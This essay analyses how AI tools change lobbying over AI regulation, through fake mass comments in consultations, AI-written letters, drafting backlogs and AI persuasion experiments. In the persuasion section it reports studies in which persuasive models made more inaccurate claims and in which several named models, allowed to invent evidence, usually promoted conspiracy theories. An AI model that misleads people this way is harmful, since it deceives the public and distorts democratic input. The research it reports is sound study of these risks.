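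A boycott by safety groups would do nothing about this, because their subscriptions are tiny compared with what AI companies earn from the rest of the economy. The larger concern is how the companies spend those earnings. Axios reported in January 2026 that AI companies were hiring more outside lobbying firms and expanding their own policy teams in Washington. Even if both sides benefited equally from AI, doubling the industry camp's lobbying budget would reduce the safety advocates' chance of passing a new bill from 16% to 12% and their chance of defending state laws from 50% to 42%.

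## Letters, comments and draft bills when both sides send more of them

AI makes letters, comments and draft bills much easier to produce, but government staff still have to deal with them. Staff can run out of time to read them all, and can lose the ability to judge from what they do read how much the senders care. Hiring more staff would fix the first problem but not the second.

### Saturation and costly signals

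An office gets overloaded because letters take less time to send but just as long to read. Suppose a supporter who used to spend half an hour on a letter now spends a minute, while a staffer still needs five minutes to read and log it. When more letters arrive than the staff can handle, they take shortcuts. Reading a random sample keeps each side's share of their attention the same as if they read every letter. Counting letters without reading them favors the side that sends the most. Reading only letters from people the staff already know favors the side with more contacts, which is usually the richer one.

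When letters become easier to write, they can stop showing a legislator how strongly the senders feel, even if the office has time to read them all. Suppose 10,000 people in a district support a safety bill, and 1,000 of them care enough to change their vote over it. When a letter takes an evening to write, 500 of those 1,000 write one, and so do 100 of the other 9,000. The legislator gets 600 letters, 83% of them from people whose votes depend on the bill. Then a tool cuts the work to a minute, and 900 of the committed supporters write, along with 4,500 of the others. The legislator now gets 5,400 letters, but only 17% are from people whose votes depend on the bill. These numbers are invented, but they show how each letter can become a much weaker sign of conviction even when every sender is real and sincere.

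Groups with many supporters and little money have the most to lose if officials discount letters, because sending them in volume was one of the few things these groups could do cheaply. Suppose letters make up 4 of the safety advocates' 10 units of effort and 5 of industry's 50. If officials ignored letters entirely, the advocates would have 6 effective units against industry's 45. With a decisiveness of 0.5, the advocates' chance of passing a new bill would fall from 16% to 14%, and their chance of defending state laws against preemption from 50% to 45%. A group that does little except mobilise volunteers would lose a far larger share of its influence than the advocates as a whole.

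### Fake comments on net neutrality

Both sides of the fight over net neutrality automated their comments in 2017. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, had asked for comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped broadband companies from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general investigated and concluded in a 2021 report, *Fake Comments*, that nearly 18 million were fake.

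A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for more than 8.5 million of the fakes. It spent $4.2 million on them, about 50 cents each. The money went to marketing firms that were supposed to recruit real supporters, for example by offering prizes. Most of the firms instead submitted comments in the names of people who had never agreed to take part. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, so Schneier on Security goes too far in saying they orchestrated it.

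On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used simple software to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules under invented names, almost matching the number produced by a $4.2 million campaign. If the FCC had only counted comments, the two sets of fake comments would nearly have cancelled out, as the symmetry argument predicts. But they also made the roughly 4 million genuine comments harder to find.

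The FCC repealed the rules that December. Its majority had proposed the repeal and had the votes for it, so the fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome. They still hurt the defenders of net neutrality more than the supporters of repeal. The defenders needed the commission to take public comments seriously, and the fraud gave it a good reason to disregard the total.

Large comment campaigns have become more common since then. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) examined the US government's main website for commenting on proposed regulations, which the FCC doesn't use. Agencies published an average of 279,000 comments a year there from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few proposals with very large responses drove the growth. Much of that growth came before language models could write a decent letter, so it isn't a measure of AI use. Schneier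 on Security cites a better indication, a 2025 estimate that people had used AI to help write a fifth of submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

### Bots in a vaping consultation

In October 2026, press reports said that AI bots had flooded a British government consultation on vaping. The reports were based on a short paper in *Tobacco Control* by public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore. The consultation drew 118,756 responses in 2023, and the health department classed 90,835 of them (76%) as coming from bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026).

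The department had published that count more than two years earlier, in the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), and had left the bot responses out of its analysis. Maani and Gilmore used a freedom of information request to find out what the bots had sent. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the bots ticked boxes for just three questions and wrote no text. Almost all opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. With the bots included, 81.3% of respondents appeared to oppose the restrictions, but 79.6% of the remaining respondents supported them.

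The Guardian called the bots AI, but the paper doesn't identify the technology, and a basic script can tick three boxes. The case is therefore poor evidence about language models, but better evidence about detection. Officials caught the bots because their data didn't fit the route a person takes through the form, and because many responses were duplicates sent rapidly from a few internet addresses. An AI agent of 2026 could go through the form page by page and write a different comment each time. If a campaign did that in 2023, its responses might not be included in the 90,835.

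The department withheld the technical data, so Maani and Gilmore could not check its classification. They could not identify the sender either, though they thought the pattern was consistent with the tobacco industry's past use of mass submissions. In an earlier British consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from organised campaigns.

Whoever sent the bot responses gained nothing, because the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. Real respondents lost little, since the fakes were easy to remove. A flood of fake responses does more damage when officials can't tell them from real ones.

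### Philip Morris and the EU consultation

In 2026, the European Commission invited the public to comment on plans to tighten two tobacco laws and received more than 80,000 responses in a month. According to NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company’s* (2026), 97% of similar consultations get fewer than 1,000 responses.

Many came through "Your Voice Your Choice", a tool from the tobacco company Philip Morris International. Posters in tobacco shops and the website of IQOS, the company's heated-tobacco brand, directed customers to it. Customers answered questions about their smoking and chose which aspects of the policy mattered to them, and the tool wrote a first-person response for them to send to the Commission. Eleven of the 12 aspects led to arguments against stricter rules. When reporters tested the tool, it often added arguments the user had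 not selected, such as the claim that stricter rules could backfire.

Reporters from the Dutch broadcaster NOS and the investigative programme Pointer ran more than 65,000 responses from 15 countries through Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and also used their own statistical models. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* puts the AI-written share at about 30%. Torbidoni (2026), in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*, quotes Pointer's figure of 35%. That agrees with the count of 22,500 such responses in the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026). In the Netherlands, the share was 71% of 786 responses.

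False alarms can't explain a result this large. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged one human text in 20, it would produce at most about 3,300 false alarms in 65,000 responses. Missed AI text may be the bigger source of error. NL Times reports that nine in ten Dutch-language responses appeared to come from the company's tool. If that refers to the same 786 responses, about 150 came from the tool without being flagged as fully AI-written, perhaps because users had edited them.

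A detector also can't show what the sender believed. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a sincere opinion gets the same score as someone who clicks through a company's menu without reading it, so the 35% is a poor estimate of the share of responses that misrepresented their senders. The reporters' more careful count is more useful. They linked 370 Dutch responses to the tool with high confidence, and only six of those supported tighter rules. The tool attracted customers who already disliked the rules, so a neutral tool would also have produced mostly opposition, though probably less of it.

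Philip Morris replied that users had full control of their responses and could edit them or decide not to send them. It told DutchNews that it had used standard AI settings to make the texts readable, and it denied steering anyone. According to Torbidoni, it also accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit thousands of citizens whose views they disliked. The company is right that adults who vape are entitled to object to rules on vaping and that using AI doesn't make their objections fake, but its denial of steering is hard to believe, given the menu.

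Other companies and groups ran campaigns too. In a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s*, the Dutch MP Synhaeve (2026) said British American Tobacco had a similar tool. Eunews (2026) also mentions Clearing the Air, a website that campaigns for vaping. Health groups mobilise their supporters in the same way, and each side's campaign gives the other a reason to run one. In *have your say on tobacco and vape packaging appearance and display*, ASH asked people to respond to a British consultation on packaging, partly because an industry-backed campaign claimed to have generated more than 1,700 responses.

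The Commission said it would take the AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses. In October it published a summary of a separate questionnaire on the same laws. In *A story of two consultations*, on the Clearing the Air website, Beckett complains that this summary ignored all 82,087 free-text responses. Those responses let people ask for strict rules for cigarettes and lighter ones for vapes, a distinction the questionnaire did not allow. Beckett is an interested party, and the Commission may have left the responses out simply because they belonged to a different exercise. But if officials did discount the whole set, they disregarded people who had written their own responses as well as those who had used the tool.

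The same thing could happen in a consultation on AI rules. Suppose 10,000 people write in support of a safety rule, and an opponent uses a tool to generate 10,000 responses against it. If officials can't tell the two apart and disregard both, the opponent has cancelled out the real responses without persuading anybody. Flooding a consultation with generated comments therefore benefits whichever side has less genuine support. Safety advocates might have less support on some questions, but a coalition with less money than its opponents has more reason to want officials to keep taking public comments into account.

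### Letters to legislators

In *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators treat AI-written letters differently from human-written ones. In 2020 they sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, wrote the rest. The letters took left-wing or right-wing positions on six issues, including gun control and health care.

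Legislators answered about one in six letters, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The response rate for AI-written letters was about two percentage points lower, and the difference was not statistically significant on three of the six issues. The letters could usually pass as a constituent's, even though the model that wrote them is now long obsolete.

Each legislator received only four or five letters, so the experiment did not test saturation. It also measured replies, and a polite reply may have no connection with how a legislator votes. Models have become much better writers since 2020, which has probably removed whatever signs showed that GPT-3 had written a letter. Schneier on Security reports that congressional staff now use AI to handle constituents' email, so a reply is even weaker evidence that anyone considered the letter. Legislators also have more reason than in 2020 to suspect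 that a machine wrote a letter, so someone who spends an evening writing one may get no more credit than someone who spends a minute.

The best measurement of how much such a signal can weaken comes from hiring. In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye studied 5 million cover letters on an online freelancing platform that had introduced a tool that wrote letters tailored to each job. Before the tool, a letter that closely matched the job advertisement suggested that the applicant had read it and made an effort. Freelancers with access to the tool wrote letters that matched more closely, and employers called them back more often. But across the platform, the correlation between a close match and a callback fell by 51%, and employers relied more on other evidence, including applicants' work histories.

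The tool helped the people who used it but made everyone's letters less informative. The same could happen with letters to legislators, and if it did, a supporter would still be right to use AI. The comparison is loose, though, because an employer wants to know how good one applicant is, while a legislator wants to know how many people care about an issue and how strongly. Employers also bear the consequences of a bad choice themselves, so they may adjust faster than a legislative office that can send everyone the same reply.

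The employers' response is the more worrying part for safety advocates. A legislative office that can no longer learn much from letters may rely more on groups it has known for years, as employers relied on work histories. Established trade associations would gain from that, and a well-established safety group could too, but a new safety group would lose even if all its members were genuine.

AI also helps people who have something specific to say. Agencies can easily dismiss a general complaint, but most people have no time to learn the details of a regulation. Schneier on Security argues that AI makes it easy to write a detailed, relevant comment. A nurse who has seen a medical chatbot give dangerous advice could use AI to connect that experience to a particular clause. That comment would be worth reading however many others arrived, because it would contain a fact the agency might not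 otherwise learn.

### Draft bills

Draft bills go to a much smaller office than letters do. In the US House of Representatives, the Office of the Legislative Counsel turns members' proposals into legal text. *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) cites workload figures from testimony by Warren Burke, the legislative counsel. In the Congress of 2023–2024, the office prepared 30,494 bills, almost three for every one that members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. For the 78 attorneys it had in 2025, the same workload would be about 333 drafts each per year, or more than one every working day.

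The office has 59% more attorneys than in the Congress of 2019–2020, but their average experience has fallen by 22%, and 58% have served for less than ten years. Most of the drafts in these figures date from before AI drafting became routine in the House, so the figures show that the office had little time to spare when AI drafts began to arrive, but don't measure how much work AI has added.

There is less evidence that AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write from scratch. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who work or have worked with the office, but this claim comes from one unnamed person who has advised the office on technology. It is still plausible. A bill can look finished and still define a term differently from the law it amends, so a lawyer has to check every clause and then ask the member what it was meant to do. A page of plain English explaining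 what the member wants may be quicker to work from, so a safety group might get its bill sooner by sending a clear note than forty pages of AI-written text.

Newer models will make fewer such errors, and the office can use them to check drafts. But if an outside group can draft a bill in ten minutes, more groups will ask members to introduce one, and somebody still has to decide whether each bill does what its sponsor intends.

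A queue helps whichever side is content with existing law, which in Congress can be either one. Suppose congestion stopped one in ten of the bills that would otherwise have passed, whichever side wanted them. The advocates' chance of passing a new bill would fall from 16% to 15%, while their chance of defending state laws would rise from 50% to 55%. On these figures, a backlog in the drafting office would help the advocates more than it hurt them.

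That result depends on bills being handled in the order they arrive. A preemption bill backed by the White House or the House leadership would probably go to the front of the queue, while an ordinary member's safety bill would not. Industry can also pay former legislative lawyers to write text that needs little revision. Delay also hurts safety advocates in the states, where they have been trying to pass new laws. Many state legislatures meet for only a few months a year, so a three-week delay in drafting can keep a bill from passing that session.

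### What receiving offices can do

Officials have four main remedies: checking who sends responses, weighing their content and ignoring their number, using AI to sort them, and making senders disclose who helped them. No single one would have worked in all three consultations.

| Remedy | Net neutrality, 2017 | Vaping bots, 2023 | Philip Morris tool, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Would have stopped most fakes | Would have stopped them | Little effect, because real people pressed send |
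| Substance over counts | Would have made the fakes pointless | Would have made them pointless | Partial, because the texts contained arguments |
| AI sorting | Could have grouped similar comments | Simple checks were enough | Could have grouped texts with the same arguments |
| Disclosure | No effect on people willing to lie | No effect on bots | Would have shown who wrote the text |

Identity checks are the most direct way to screen out invented people. An office would have to contact each person or use some form of official identification, rather than just ask for a name and address, because the marketing firms in 2017 had plenty of real ones. Lighter barriers, such as CAPTCHA puzzles or limits on responses from one internet address, would stop a crude script but are weak against current AI agents. Strict barriers also keep out real people. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the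 Guardian that every barrier against bots makes it harder for the public to take part, according to Bot Mutiny. Even so, the side with more real supporters should usually want identity checks, as long as they take only a minute or two and don't reveal people's names to their employers. An employee of an AI company who supports a safety rule may not want to say so in public.

US rulemaking law already comes close to putting the substance of comments above their number. Marcum and Paine, who used to process public comments as federal officials, point out that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many they receive. They say that very large responses often contain only a few comments with useful information. Ignoring the count removes any reason to send a million copies of the same letter. It does less to discourage sending a thousand different, competent briefs, which AI can now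 write. Agencies have to answer significant objections before they finish a rule, so an opponent of a new AI regulation could slow it down by raising hundreds of them. Safety advocates could do the same to a rule that weakened existing protections.

Legislators can't ignore numbers so easily, since their jobs depend on them. A high count doesn't prove fraud, either. The Critic, defending 18,480 responses to an EU consultation on vape taxes, points out that 4.6 million people responded to one on daylight saving time in 2018. A legislator who wants to know what constituents think would learn more from a poll with a random sample, because letter-writing can't skew the result. But polls are worse than letters used to be at finding the few people who care a great deal.

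AI sorting helps officials handle more comments than they could read one by one. The British health department used a simple version on the 27,921 responses left after it removed those from bots. The response form had 27 boxes for written comments, so there could have been up to about 750,000 separate texts. Software grouped individuals' answers by the words they used, and at least two officials reviewed the groups and a sample of quotes. Officials identified the themes in the 896 organisations' responses by hand.

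That was a sensible use of staff time, but it gave organisations closer attention than individuals. A safety group may therefore do better by submitting one good analysis under its own name than by asking 5,000 members to write. Sorting by theme can also hide a point that only one person makes. Once senders know that a model screens their comments first, they can revise their drafts until a similar model rates them as important. Both sides could learn to do this, but the side with better tools would learn faster.

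Disclosure would have helped most with Philip Morris, whose name, according to the National Committee Against Smoking, appeared on its tool only in small print. The British consultation required every respondent to declare links to the tobacco industry. Only 307 declared any, and the government summarised their views but did not consider them when deciding policy. It justified this by citing an international treaty that obliges governments to protect health policy from tobacco companies. No such treaty covers AI companies, and excluding their views would be a mistake anyway, because they have information about their models that regulators need.

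A narrower rule would have each sender disclose whether an organisation supplied the text or the tool, and if so, which organisation. Senders could evade it by lying, but a company running a public campaign would find it hard to tell thousands of customers to lie. The rule would also apply to safety groups that give their members template letters. Those groups should accept it, since a letter openly from a campaign still shows that someone was willing to sign it.

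Penalties after the event are slower. The Dutch advertising watchdog later reprimanded Philip Morris because its tool's texts presented alternative tobacco products favourably, which broke the ban on tobacco advertising, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*. By then the Commission already had the responses. An AI company that built a similar tool would not face that ban, so a consultation on AI rules would need its disclosure requirement in place before it opened.

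## Whether better evidence and public support survive two-sided persuasion

Suppose both sides have equally good AI tools, and officials can tell real supporters from invented ones. Safety advocates and their industry opponents might then each expect to win because they think they have better arguments or more public support. Both would be assuming that persuasion works better for people who are right, which experiments with AI persuaders only partly support.

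### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls a way of winning disputes a symmetric weapon if it works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. Violence is an example, since the stronger army usually wins regardless of its cause. An asymmetric weapon works better for people who are right. In an essay quoted in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, Alexander calls logical debate asymmetric, but only "in ideal conditions", which may never occur in real life.

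The asymmetry can also favour the wrong side, as Alexander worries in a later essay, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019). Defenders of a sound practice can lose a debate if they can't explain why it works. Safety advocates may have this trouble with the most severe risks, because much of their case concerns disasters that haven't happened, while a company can point to a data centre and count the jobs. Industry has a similar problem, because nobody can interview the patients who would have benefited from a drug that regulation delayed.

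Both camps believe they are right, so the argument is useful only as a conditional. If safety advocates are right about a factual question, does AI make it easier for them to win on it? The answer also applies to industry wherever industry is right. Each camp is probably right about something, and an advocate could be right that companies leave dangerous incidents unreported but badly wrong about what an audit costs.

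### How AI changes people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted about it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on the 100-point scale.

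Models were more persuasive when told to argue with facts and evidence. That instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the most persuasive models also made more errors. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

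The errors seem to be a by-product of saying more, since telling one model to fabricate evidence made it less accurate but no more persuasive. An honest campaign therefore loses little persuasive power by refusing to invent facts. It still has to check what its model writes, because asking for a persuasive, fact-filled argument can produce false claims.

Newer models are more persuasive than the best human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, participants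 could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21 pence.

AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When AI was limited to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the accurate ones were about as persuasive as the inaccurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied.

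Two lobbies using the same model can both produce 37 claims in a few minutes, so neither gains an advantage over the other from this ability. But the model does make gifted writers and debaters less valuable in text conversations, which hurts whichever side had more of them. The experiments don't show whether the same is true of a committee hearing, where people argue in person and often know each other.

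### Whether true conclusions are easier to argue for

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a truth advantage. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. Fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so the AI that argued against them was nearly always on the correct side. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o and measured belief on a 100-point scale.

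| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

In the first two versions, the AI arguing for the truth was no more persuasive on average than the AI arguing against it. Adding an instruction to be accurate barely weakened the AI arguing for the truth but cut the other's effect by more than half, partly because the model sometimes changed sides once it started listing facts. The AI could still mislead people by choosing true facts that supported a false conclusion, which is hard to catch by checking claims one at a time.

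An accuracy rule therefore tends to favor the side with better evidence, but only if both sides have to follow it. In the fourth experiment, the models were allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them instead, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted them. A lobby that wanted to mislead people could choose a model that was more likely to comply. If every provider enforced accuracy, AI companies would decide what counts as accurate in a dispute about their own regulation. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern in their 2026 study, that suppliers could give one side an advantage by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

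Accurate arguments had a greater advantage when people were asked what they would say publicly. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. AI that argued for a theory had much less effect on what people would post. This could help an accurate campaign recruit people to testify or write under their own names. The effect would probably be smaller for AI policy, because being wrong about audits is less embarrassing than believing in chemtrails.

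### When people hear both sides

None of these participants had a rival AI answering the first one as it spoke, as they would in an evenly matched campaign. Election experiments usually lack a rival AI too. In one described by Smithsonian magazine, Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two points towards Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the pro-Trump model made far more inaccurate claims. That might explain why it moved voters less, but the two chatbots also talked to different groups of voters. If both had talked to everybody, much of their effect could have cancelled out.

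The conspiracy experiments came closer to testing a reply. After the AI had argued for a false theory, participants had a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. That is encouraging for whichever side is right, but the researchers also told participants that the first AI had misled them. In a fight over a bill, each lobby accuses the other of misleading people, and no neutral party settles which accusation is true.

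Researchers who study how people could supervise very capable AI have run fuller two-sided tests. They have two AIs argue for opposite answers to a factual question and ask a person to decide which is right. For comparison, other people hear a single AI that is right half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19 and recruited 68 people, half of whom had sceptical views about the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments and had 507 participants across its human experiments.

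| Study | Who argued | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two AIs on opposite sides | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One AI | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two AIs on opposite sides | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Hearing both sides helped in each study, while hearing only one did not. But 57.6% accuracy is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

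The single AI in the COVID-19 study was more persuasive when it was right. It changed the participant's answer 75% of the time when it was right and the participant was wrong, compared with 51% when it was wrong and the participant was right. Overall accuracy didn't improve, because more participants started out right and could be talked out of a correct answer. The side that is right can still end up worse off if people who already agree with it hear only from the other side.

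These results allow a rough estimate for the contest model. In the COVID-19 study, debate multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.4. If AI multiplied safety advocates' odds of winning by the same factor when they were right, their chance of passing a bill would rise from 16% to 21%, and their chance of defending state laws against preemption would rise from 50% to 58%. If industry were right, the advocates' chances would fall by a similar factor.

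That estimate is generous. The two debaters had equal time, which a richer lobby has no reason to grant. The questions had known answers, unlike the question of whether developers should pay for annual audits. The studies also compared people's answers before and after an AI debate, but didn't compare AI debates with debates between people. Legislators could hear from both sides long before language models, so some of the improvement was already available to them.

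A legislative office might have an AI judge the arguments instead. In one setting, Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of the debates, and the researchers deliberately used weaker models as judges. An office that used last year's model to assess arguments written by this year's would similarly have a weaker model judging a stronger one's arguments.

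### Getting people to listen

Most voters will never spend ten minutes discussing AI liability with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same before having one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

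The most likely reason for the gap is that people seldom bring up economic policy with a chatbot, and they probably bring up frontier AI rules even less. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an open attempt to persuade them. The 21 points shouldn't be compared with the 5-point lead over the debaters, because that lead is measured on a 100-point agreement scale.

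CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that some campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages, mostly to hear from voters but sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no sign of superhuman persuasion outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, expects real influence to be harder than the experiments suggest. But an effect of a percentage point or two would be hard to see in an election, so the lack of visible cases is weak evidence that there are none.

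Persuasion also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A bill can take two years to pass, so a lobby would have to repeat the conversations or time them for the week of the vote.

Openness also makes chatbots less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 UK policy positions tested, by an estimated two points or more on each. The study covered positions on which AI had already proved persuasive, so the average reduction across all political issues might be smaller. A disclosure rule would weaken both sides' chatbots, but it would least affect a side that relied on support it already had.

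### What the public wants from AI rules

In the United States, safety advocates start with more public support than their opponents, at least on general questions. Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) found that 80% of Americans preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer such rules. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 58% of people worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

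Gallup's question is more demanding because it mentions a downside. But it omits other downsides that industry would raise, such as losing ground to China. It also combines safety with data security, which many people want for reasons unrelated to severe risks. Pew surveyed people in August 2024 and Gallup in spring 2025, so support may have changed since.

Neither question settles the main dispute between the two camps. Someone who wants safety rules could favour either strict state laws or the single national framework that Leading the Future says it wants. Polls would probably find a majority for "one clear national standard" and also for "letting states protect their residents". Each camp can commission the question that suits it, so a legislator should give more weight to a poll that presents both sides' arguments before asking its question.

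Opinions on the details of AI policy, such as liability for frontier developers, are probably easy to move. In the experiments that Scientific American describes, the largest shift was on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, about which most voters presumably had weaker opinions than they had about Trump. Liability is more like the ballot measure than a presidential election in this respect. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade.

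When both sides persuade equally well, the more popular side loses support because its opponents have more people to convert. In the 2026 experiments, AI persuaded 48% of the people who had started out opposed to its position. Suppose 80% of voters support a safety rule and 20% oppose it, and each side's AI talks to a random 5% of voters. At that rate, industry's AI converts 1.9% of the electorate and the safety advocates' AI converts 0.5%, so support falls from 80% to 78.6%. With so few conversations the majority is safe, but if everyone had them often, equal persuasion would push opinion towards an even split. Hearing both sides together might prevent some of this shift if the majority is also right on the facts.

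### Visible votes and quiet politics

Public support affects how politicians vote only if voters might notice the vote. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made rules on hostile takeovers, a subject few voters cared about. Culpepper found that in this "quiet politics" managers' organisations usually got the rules they wanted, because politicians had little to gain from learning the details and relied on business for expertise. When voters were angry about executive pay, politicians competed to respond, and managers had less control over the result.

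The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws fits the noisy half of this account. The question was simple enough for a headline, and governors and child-safety groups had made it a public fight. But the margin exaggerates how firmly senators opposed the moratorium. Days earlier, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz had agreed on a shorter version. The near-unanimous vote came only after Blackburn abandoned that deal, when it was clear which side would win and hardly any senators wanted to be on record against it.

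New York's RAISE Act involved both kinds of politics. The legislature passed it openly, and the governor's office then negotiated the weaker final version. A voter who supported "AI safety rules" would still see an AI safety law and could easily miss that it had been weakened. Many details that determine a law's strictness are just as easy to miss, such as the computing power above which a model counts as frontier, or whether a company may choose its own auditor. A legislator can't tell from an 80% majority for safety rules what voters want on either point.

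AI could draw public attention to some lobbying fights that would otherwise get little. A safety group that spots a weakening amendment can use AI to send reporters a clear explanation within minutes. But reporters and voters have limited attention, and the other side can use AI to propose more amendments. If a group can get two clauses into the news in a session and its opponents seek changes to twenty, the other eighteen will stay out of the news. The group should choose its two carefully and favor clauses that a voter can understand in a sentence.

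Better evidence could influence a technical amendment even without publicity, because the audience may be one staffer who wants to get it right. That staffer can now ask an AI to test a company's estimate of compliance costs, which weakens business's monopoly on expertise. The debate experiments suggest that this works best when the staffer sees both sides' arguments, so a safety group has to learn of the amendment in time to reply, and the staffer has to read the reply. The staffer's boss must also want the correct answer. If a senator has already promised a company the change, a better analysis is unlikely to stop it.

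If both sides automate equally, safety advocates should therefore keep their advantage in a visible fight over whether to have rules at all. That advantage comes mostly from opinions the public already held, and AI adds little to it. Advocates can show a senator a poll without superhuman persuasion. In obscure fights, public support gives them little advantage, and the outcome depends more on access and expertise. The midterms can't test this, because party explains most of the results.

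### When events change the subject

A dangerous incident can suddenly draw public attention to an issue that had received little. From 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on the American drug industry and sought stricter rules, with little success. In July 1962 newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, had caused severe birth defects, and that an official at the Food and Drug Administration had kept it off the US market. The news won support for the bill Kefauver had already prepared, and that October Congress passed a drug law without a single vote against it. The law required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it, a requirement that had little to do with why thalidomide was harmful.

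In the contest model, an incident that doubled the odds of change would raise the safety advocates' chance of passing a new bill from 16% to 28%. To get the same increase from lobbying, they would have to quadruple their budget while industry's stayed the same. The doubling is only an illustration, but it shows how easily one event could outweigh the differences in software or persuasive skill estimated so far.

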